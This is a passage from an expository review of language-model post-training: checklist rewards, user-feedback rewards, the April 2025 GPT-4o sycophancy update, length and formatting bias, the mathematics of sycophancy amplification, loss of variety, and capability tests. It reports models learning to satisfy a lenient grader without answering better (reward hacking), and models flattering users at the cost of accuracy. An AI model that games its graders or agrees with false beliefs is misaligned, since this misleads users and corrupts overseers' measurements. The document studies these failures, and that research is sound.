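| Checklist written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

An AI model wrote checklists about as well as people did when it had a good answer to work from. Without one, its checklists were hardly better than rating answers against the reference. Writing and applying checklists therefore takes little human effort, but reliable reference answers remain scarce in subjects where few people can write them.

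GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to produce answers that judge scores highly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, the relative gain was at most 7%.

### Models that learn to satisfy the checklist

In a later Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how far models exploit the judge. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, then had three leading AI models mark the answers again. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted as met. With GPT-4o-mini, the share that all three other models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrongly accepted cases, the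 criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

The medical model trained with the stronger judge still got worse in some respects. Judges with the checklist preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of requests, but without the checklist the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

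Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the contents of the checklists are the cause. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and under 9% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted material. People and AI models can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that removing the pitfall criteria from their AI-written checklists made no difference to the score, which is a sign of this difficulty.

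*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger reversal in a 4-billion-parameter model. Training raised its usual HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of criteria, which doctors agreed on and the training hadn't used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. To "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the advice to seek care.

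Gunjal and colleagues' 31% gain was in the usual kind of HealthBench score, so it doesn't establish that the advice got better overall.

Cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. The paper attributes much of the fall to adding up the criteria. Before any training, the researchers edited 300 of the original model's answers and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

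The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. In the bicarbonate example, a developer could group the safe dose with the reason for a partial correction and the warning about correcting too fast. An answer without the dose would then lose all 2.6 points for the group and score 51% instead of 81%. With added conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care, the method raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. This is still far below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model covered fewer of the usual criteria.

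Checklist training does work in some areas. Judges without a checklist almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing, and they preferred its general conversation more than half the time. On science, two AI judges gave opposite verdicts. Doctors didn't mark the medical answers in this experiment either; an AI model did, using criteria that doctors had written.

Other researchers change the checklist or how training uses it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. It tests this method with a stronger AI judge from a different model family, and acknowledges that this judge isn't ground truth. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts.

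### Reward models from web text

Researchers can train a reward model without asking a human or an AI to judge answers. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut passages of mathematical web text in two. For each opening, they treated the real continuation as the winner and the continuations of other passages as losers, so a batch of 32 passages yields 992 comparisons. Cutting passages mid-sentence worked much better than cutting them between sentences, probably because the wrong continuations then came from more similar text and were harder to reject.

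After training on 11 million tokens, one reward model gained 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer, and 16.1 points on its mathematics part. Fan and colleagues then used a larger reward model of this kind to train two language models. The table shows the language models' accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward model used for training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
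|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 42.3% |
| Same network without web-text training | 39.9% | 42.8% |
| Web-text reward model | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| Skywork's 3B reward model, from 26 million curated pairs | 43.9% | 46.5% |

On the smaller language model, the web-text reward model comes close to Skywork's, but it raised accuracy by only about two points more than a network with no reward training. Reinforcement learning with that network's scores raised accuracy by 13.1 points (second row).

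This method makes comparisons almost free, but their standard is weak because a real continuation only shows what some author wrote next, which may be wrong or unkind. Fan and colleagues see the method as a way to reduce the need for human feedback. In one test, training on ordinary preference data raised a reward model's RewardBench 2 score by 10.4 points when the model had first learned from web text, and by 6.5 points when it hadn't.

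### Reactions from users

Users judge answers without being paid when they click a thumbs-up, edit a draft before sending it, or keep a suggested line of code. These actions are indirect evidence of quality, because a programmer may accept code that contains a bug, and someone who rewrites an email may just have changed their mind.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of heart reactions in its Meta AI chatbot. Users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples of which 10% had one. Unless they repeated examples, collecting those 100,000 hearts took about 100 million messages. A product as large as Meta's can still gather plenty of hearts at that rate.

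The reward model's average score predicted changes in the rate of hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues then added this reward model to their existing rewards for helpfulness and safety and ran an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. A small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%. From a base of 0.1%, the larger increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

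Both versions scored lower on the reward models for helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones, and they often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began ending its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Another Meta team gave user signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In A/B tests, seven of the eight publicly released versions increased how much people used the product. The team's goal was engagement and it had millions of real conversations to learn from, but it used trained annotators' preferences as its main reward. User signals were still noisy after heavy filtering, whereas the team could control the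 quality and mix of its annotators' comparisons. It used predicted thumbs-ups and predicted replies within ten minutes only to help select example answers for fine-tuning.

Written complaints and corrections contain more information than a click, but they aren't easy to use either. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) extracted such feedback from public chat logs. Training on the content of the feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

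### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main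 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account reports a training run without the clicks, so how much the clicks contributed is uncertain.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up clicks, among other things, so this one relied partly on the same signal as the new reward and could easily miss the same fault. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model.

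The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had a huge number of user clicks, but the useful warning came from a few people who knew how the model was supposed to behave. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over doubts like theirs, even when the A/B test results look good.

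## Before-and-after comparisons: style, agreement and variety

Asking a model the same question before and after preference tuning gives a first idea of what the training changes. Lambert prints a pair of answers about RLHF from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. After SFT, the model wrote about 290 words in four plain paragraphs. After DPO, it wrote about 540 words, including thirteen list items that each start with a bold label. The answer nearly doubled in length even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that corrects for length.

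Both answers describe ordinary reinforcement learning, list several kinds of feedback and warn that human feedback is expensive and inconsistent. Only the DPO answer explains that the system infers a reward function from pairwise comparisons, which is the central step of the method. The SFT answer includes "preferences between actions" in a list. Some of the DPO answer's added length was therefore useful, though one pair of answers isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

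### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of RLHF's early success came from longer responses. For each of three preference datasets, they fitted a reward model and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Tokens per answer after SFT | Tokens after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length |
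|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human labels | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Forum upvotes | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 59 | 94 | 27% |

For the last column, they grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band. On WebGPT, answers of the same length scored almost the same before and after training, so nearly all of the rise in reward came from longer answers. Length explains less of the rise on Stack, probably in part because the SFT answers there were already close to the maximum length.

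Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained model's averaged 118, so training for length must have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model made its answers longer by adding description.

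The judges in this experiment were AI models standing in for people, and they may favour long answers too. The results are therefore better evidence of how little reward models had learned in 2023 than of what people want. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the data so that long answers won no more often than short ones, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so that reward model had learned something besides length.

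Since then, the makers of AlpacaEval and WildBench, two automatic tests of chat quality, have added corrections for length. Longer answers can also be better. Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, a 2024 model whose answers grew longer during RLHF while it rose ten places in Chatbot Arena.

### Features that annotators reward

Besides length, annotators may respond to features that nobody thought to measure. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for such features without choosing the features in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair of answers. They trained a small network to describe each difference using about four of 32 features, and used a language model to put each feature into words. They then estimated how much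 each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when length stayed the same.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Direct and on topic | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
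| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 |

Formatting has large effects, but so do features that go beyond style, such as whether a model refuses a request or admits that it is unsure, which affect what the user can do next. The datasets also conflict. Jokes help an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data, so a developer who mixes the datasets trains on contradictory signals. Even within Community Alignment, where annotators usually prefer bullet points, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

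These preferences carry over to reward models. A reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a test where random guessing would score 25%. After Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 votes against refusals of harmful requests, it picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time and was no worse at other tasks.

The features are correlated with people's preferences, but some of the correlations are misleading. Answers in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, mostly because the topic was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could learn to penalise the topic everywhere, even in answers to people who asked about it.

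Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, so their results can't show how much annotators value correctness. HelpSteer3 included such questions. Wang and colleagues searched its annotators' written reasons for keywords and found words about correctness in 49.4% of them and words about length in 31.2%. People don't always know why they chose an answer, and a keyword doesn't show whether a point counted for or against a response. Still, the annotators evidently considered correctness at least as often as length.

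### Reward models that exaggerate a preference

A reward model can also turn a slight human preference into a strong one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattering agreement. In one pair, the plain answer read "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", and the jargon version described exercise as facilitating "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

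On average, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's on 39.4% of pairs. For lists, they differed on only about 15%, so the higher scores the models give lists reflect what people want. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half. This probably comes from a small imbalance in the training data, where annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two used it. That slight advantage may have nothing to do with the jargon itself, since expert answers also tend to be better in other ways.

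Developers can correct some of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, added the fault to the losing answer, and trained the reward models on the altered pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, and scores on a standard test of reward models hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the reward models had already matched people's preferences and the extra training overcorrected them.

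Post-training can also reduce formatting. In *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten essays each. The base model used 28 headings, list items and other formatting marks in about 8,200 words, and the finished model used 5 in about 9,200. Em dashes fell from four to none. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and the later GPT-5.4 used 1.4, while eight published essays by people averaged 3.2. The study is small and covers all of post-training, including SFT, but it suggests that heavy formatting is a choice developers make, perhaps unintentionally, and can reverse.

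### Counting the tokens that change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) contains what looks like the strongest evidence that post-training only affects style. Lin and colleagues had a finished chat model write an answer, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

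In a comparison of the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, the chat model's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In an answer about a dog breed, the models agreed on the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size and weight. At the remaining 7.8% of positions, the chat model's tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and words that begin a list, a warning or a refusal. The two models differed less as the answer went on.

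Lin and colleagues concluded that the base model already has the knowledge and that post-training mainly teaches it the style of an assistant. They also tested base models without any post-training, putting three example answers and some general instructions before each question. The best of these models matched or beat versions that their developers had trained with SFT, or with SFT and RLHF. This is good evidence of elicitation, at least for ordinary chat requests.

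It is weaker evidence about preference tuning, because the method compares the base model with the finished one and can't separate RLHF from SFT. Two of the study's three model pairs had no RLHF. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) isolates preference tuning by comparing a DPO model with the model it started from. Again, a small share of tokens changed much more than the rest, and the changes grew as the KL penalty got weaker. The penalty applies to the whole answer, so it allows extreme changes to a few tokens.

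A few tokens can redirect a whole answer. Suppose someone asks for help with a dangerous experiment, and the chat model starts with "Sorry" where the base model would have started with "First". Given "Sorry", the base model will probably continue with a refusal too. The method would count one changed token and dozens of unchanged ones, although the user got a refusal instead of instructions. Lin and colleagues also class refusal words as stylistic, which hides a change in which requests the model answers.

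Training on checkable answers (RLVR) also changes few tokens, but its effect on mathematics scores isn't considered stylistic. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. More than 83% of token positions hardly changed under one training method, and more than 98% under another. Inserting a small fraction of the RLVR model's tokens while the base model wrote solutions gradually recovered the gains in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the RLVR model's solutions erased them. The share of changed tokens therefore can't show whether a change is superficial. SFT changed many more tokens than RLVR did, which is another reason not to attribute Lin and colleagues' whole result to RLHF.

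### Agreement at the cost of accuracy

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the cost of accuracy, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a cause in human preferences and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how such a bias in the comparisons can grow during training.

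RLHF's ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β). Suppose a user states a false belief, and the SFT model agrees with it 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting one, agreement rises to 54% with β at 1, and to 76% with β at 0.5. If corrections score one point more, agreement falls to 14% and 5%. In general, when the SFT model agrees with probability p,

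$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{agrees}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{corrects}\big]\Big)$$

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all the SFT model's answers. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way up, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.) Training increases sycophancy exactly when the bracket is positive.

Because the formula averages exponentials, a few extreme scores can determine the result. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 8. Agreeing answers average 0.08, yet with β at 1, agreement rises from 30% to 83%. A reward model that usually scores truthful answers higher can still produce a sycophantic model if it gives a few flattering answers far too high a score.

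Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears if the starting model hardly ever agrees with false claims, since p(1−p) is then close to zero. But a low starting rate protects the model only if the penalty is strong. With β at 0.1 and a one-point advantage for agreement, a model that initially agreed 0.1% of the time would agree 96% of the time at the optimum.

The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Under Bradley–Terry, which side gets the higher reward depends on the size of the majority in each pair as well as how often each side wins. Suppose people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, and choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons overall. But a 60% majority implies a reward advantage of 0.4 points and a 99% majority implies 4.6, so corrections score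 slightly higher on average. Mild sycophancy among annotators therefore does less harm if they almost always reject the worst errors.

Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are the cause, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, as with Chatbot Arena votes and thumbs-up clicks. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and haven't tested it.

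Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions. They added a wrong hint to some questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. The increase was larger when there were more answers to pick from. A model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version.

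This supports the mechanism and also means that these reward models scored truthful answers higher on most questions. A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example where agreement scores one point more, a one-point penalty would keep agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The method would need a reliable detector of agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

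Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with written rules or AI judges, but an AI judge without specific instructions about flattery could make sycophancy worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the sycophantic answer in about half of the pairs and the four reward models chose it slightly less often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it in about 75–85%.

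### Loss of variety

The exponential factor that amplifies sycophancy also makes answers less varied. Suppose an SFT model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of people prefer the first, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap is the logarithm of 1.5. Dividing that gap by β and taking the exponential gives the trained model's odds of choosing the first answer, which are 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the first answer about 98% of the time.

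Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general rule for two answers:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

Here p is the share of people who prefer answer y. The table shows how often the trained model gives the more popular answer when both answers were equally likely before training.

| Share of people who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
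|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Only a β of 1 reproduces the split in the population, but Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set it between 0.01 and 0.1. The 52% row could describe two synonyms that people like almost equally, yet at the lowest β one of them almost disappears. These figures are for the ideal solution, and real training may stop well before reaching it.

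Studies have found changes in the predicted direction. Slocum and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found less varied answers after preference tuning, including one by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024). In their own experiments, a DPO model wrote 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it often reused the same name, gender and relationship. In both stories they print, Dr. Amelia cares for her ailing father.

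The usual way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. It works token by token, so one odd word can make the rest of the answer incoherent. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the doctor stories broke down into fragments of code. Slocum and colleagues instead changed the training objective. The KL penalty both keeps the model close to its starting behaviour and keeps its answers varied, and they gave each effect its own weight. Doubling the weight on variety while leaving the other at 0.1 lowers the 98% in the example to 88%. Their model wrote more varied stories, and its text stayed readable at settings where a higher temperature produced nonsense.

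Variety also matters for problems with correct answers. Slocum and colleagues gave models up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the approach the model uses most often usually works. On the hardest set of grade-school problems, the more varied model matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts, probably because it tried more approaches.

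Preference tuning also made the model overconfident. When a well-calibrated model gives multiple-choice options a 70% probability, about 70% of those options are correct. The DPO model was clearly worse calibrated than the SFT model it started from. This fits the formula, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 whether or not the model can answer correctly.

Some loss of variety is useful. Much of the disagreement between annotators in the Anthropic data that Slocum and colleagues used may be random error. If 60% of annotators pick the correct answer and the rest make mistakes, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is better than one that copies the split. But if the other 40% prefer a different answer, the same training leaves them with one they didn't want.

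## Tests of whether each kind of training adds capability

Preference tuning can make a model's answers longer, more agreeable and less varied while still increasing the number of problems it solves. Researchers check for this increase by giving the model tests with known answers before and after the training. They have made the same comparison for RLVR, where a model may succeed much more often on a single attempt while the set of problems it can solve at all changes much less.

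### GPT-4's exam scores

In the best-known comparison, from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4's base model and its RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training doesn't substantially change a base model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed much more. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Overall, 13 scores rose and 15 fell. Much of this may be chance, because most of the exams are short. The drop in microeconomics, for example, was four questions out of 30. On the longest exam, a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

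The design of the test also left RLHF little to improve. OpenAI put similar questions with worked explanations and answers before each new one, so the base model could copy the pattern without having learned to act as an assistant. OpenAI didn't compare the two versions on essays and other written answers, because its prompts for them favoured a model that follows instructions. The result is therefore good evidence that RLHF neither added nor removed much knowledge in GPT-4, but weak evidence about tasks where the model has to work out what the user wants.

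Preference tuning can also lower test scores. Lambert quotes Alibaba's note that DPO improved human ratings of its 2023 Qwen models but worsened their benchmark results. Developers can partly control this trade-off. Olmo 3's developers gave the open model a lot of chat training, then released the version with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores instead of the versions that AI judges of chat rated highest.

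### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the claim about style its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. If a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, a few examples should be enough to teach it which format to use. The team fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, three quarters of them from web forums and the how-to site wikiHow, without preference data. Crowdworkers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged its answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

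Both figures include ties, so people strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The experiment shows that a good base model needs very little training to become a decent chatbot. Zhou and colleagues never tried preference tuning on LIMA, so their results don't show what it would have added.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) repeated LIMA's training on a smaller scale and measured correctness. One copy of Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7% of new problems correctly and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA copy's as better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. A judge can evidently mistake a chatbot's manner for competence, which weakens evidence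 based on judges' choices, including LIMA's.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. Most formatting errors had disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. Accuracy followed a power law, so each doubling of the examples multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. This is good evidence that a few examples are not always enough. However, the result concerns SFT, and more examples may only have made the model better at using reasoning it had already learned.

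Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that makes this question measurable:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ using } \theta \geq \delta \,\}$$

Here T is a task, δ is a target score and θ is the model. P is a program that can call the model and may contain a prompt, some training examples or a few added parameters. If a very short program reaches a high score, the model already contained most of what the task requires.

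A program of 4,358 bits, equivalent to about 545 characters of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's accuracy on grade-school mathematics to 72.2%. None of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6% unaided. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this result to argue, in response to Raghavendra and colleagues, that a little information can unlock a high score even if the last few points require a lot.

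Post-training made high scores reachable with much shorter programs, which is a precise sense of elicitation. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. Afterwards, going beyond 10,000 bits made almost no difference. But post-training also raised the best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. This could be new capability, or they may not have found the best programs for the base model, since nobody can prove that a shorter or better program doesn't exist. The developers had also included training problems from the same test in post-training.

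*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a different conclusion with a narrower test, which adjusted only a base model's output layer to imitate the finished model. This cut the model's toxicity score from 0.77 to zero but raised its mathematics accuracy only from 3.7% to 14.0%, well short of the finished model. The paper concluded that alignment goes deeper than surface changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to draw out what a model knows. On their measure, other methods got higher scores with shorter programs, so the shortfall in mathematics may reflect the method used.

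### Preference tuning on standard tests

None of those experiments separates the effect of preference tuning from that of SFT. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model that had already been through SFT and tuned copies of it on 14 preference datasets. The table shows scores for some of the tuned copies.

| Training after SFT | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions |
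|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO, Anthropic's human comparisons | 54.7 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| DPO, Chatbot Arena votes (2024) | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, UltraFeedback | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 |

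Knowledge scores hardly changed, as with GPT-4. Truthfulness and instruction following improved most, by 12.7 and 8.6 points with DPO on UltraFeedback. Part of the instruction-following score comes from AlpacaEval, where an AI judge picks the better answer, so style probably accounts for some of that gain. The truthfulness test uses questions that have a popular but false answer. A model that stops giving the false answer may have learned the true one before this training.

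Across all the tests, DPO raised the average score by 1.3 points with Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons and by 4.2 with UltraFeedback's AI-labelled ones. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the difference can't be attributed to the judges alone. UltraFeedback's judge rated several qualities of each answer separately, and Ivison and colleagues found that such ratings mattered more than how good the answers were.

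Reinforcement learning with a reward model beat DPO on reasoning and coding when both used the same data. Ivison and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning made models far more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step without examples to copy, and they suggest that this explains the gain in reasoning. If so, preference comparisons taught the model when to use a method it already had, which led to more correct answers.

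### Learning from two weak answers

Preference tuning can improve a model even when both answers in every pair are worse than its own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT. Tülu 3's developers had used strong models to write the winning answers in their preference data. In the new experiment, the winning answers came from models with about 3 billion parameters and were paired with answers from still weaker models. DPO on these pairs worked as well as DPO on the original data, with an average score 0.4 points higher in the best case. With winning answers from Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 5.5 points, although Llama 3.2 3B was worse at such problems than the model being trained.

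SFT on the same winning answers would pull the stronger model towards the weaker one's level. DPO works differently because it learns from the difference between the two answers. Suppose the model in training checks its arithmetic in 60% of its answers, the winners in 50% and the losers in 30%. Imitating the winners would lower the rate from 60% towards 50%. But in pairs where only one answer includes a check, it is the winner 70% of the time:

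$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.7$$

Under Bradley–Terry, if checking is the only difference that matters and β is 1, this multiplies the odds of checking by 0.7/0.3. The model's odds rise from 1.5 to 3.5, so it now checks 78% of the time. Mistakes that are equally common in winners and losers cancel out, but training amplifies any that are more common in the winners, just as it amplifies checking. The method therefore works only if the better of the two weak models is better in the ways the training is meant to teach.

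These pairs show that training on comparisons can raise the score on a test with known answers, even when no answer in the pairs is better than the model could already produce. The result also fits elicitation well, because the model had no better solution to copy. No person judged the pairs, so they don't show that human labels have the same effect.

### Counting attempts

RLVR raises scores much more, but pass@k reveals whether training made new problems solvable. Researchers estimate it by sampling n answers to a problem, counting the c correct ones and calculating the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

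$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then average over problems. With 2 correct answers in 32, pass@1 is 6% and pass@8 is 44%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves seven of them on 80% of attempts and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
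|---|---|---|
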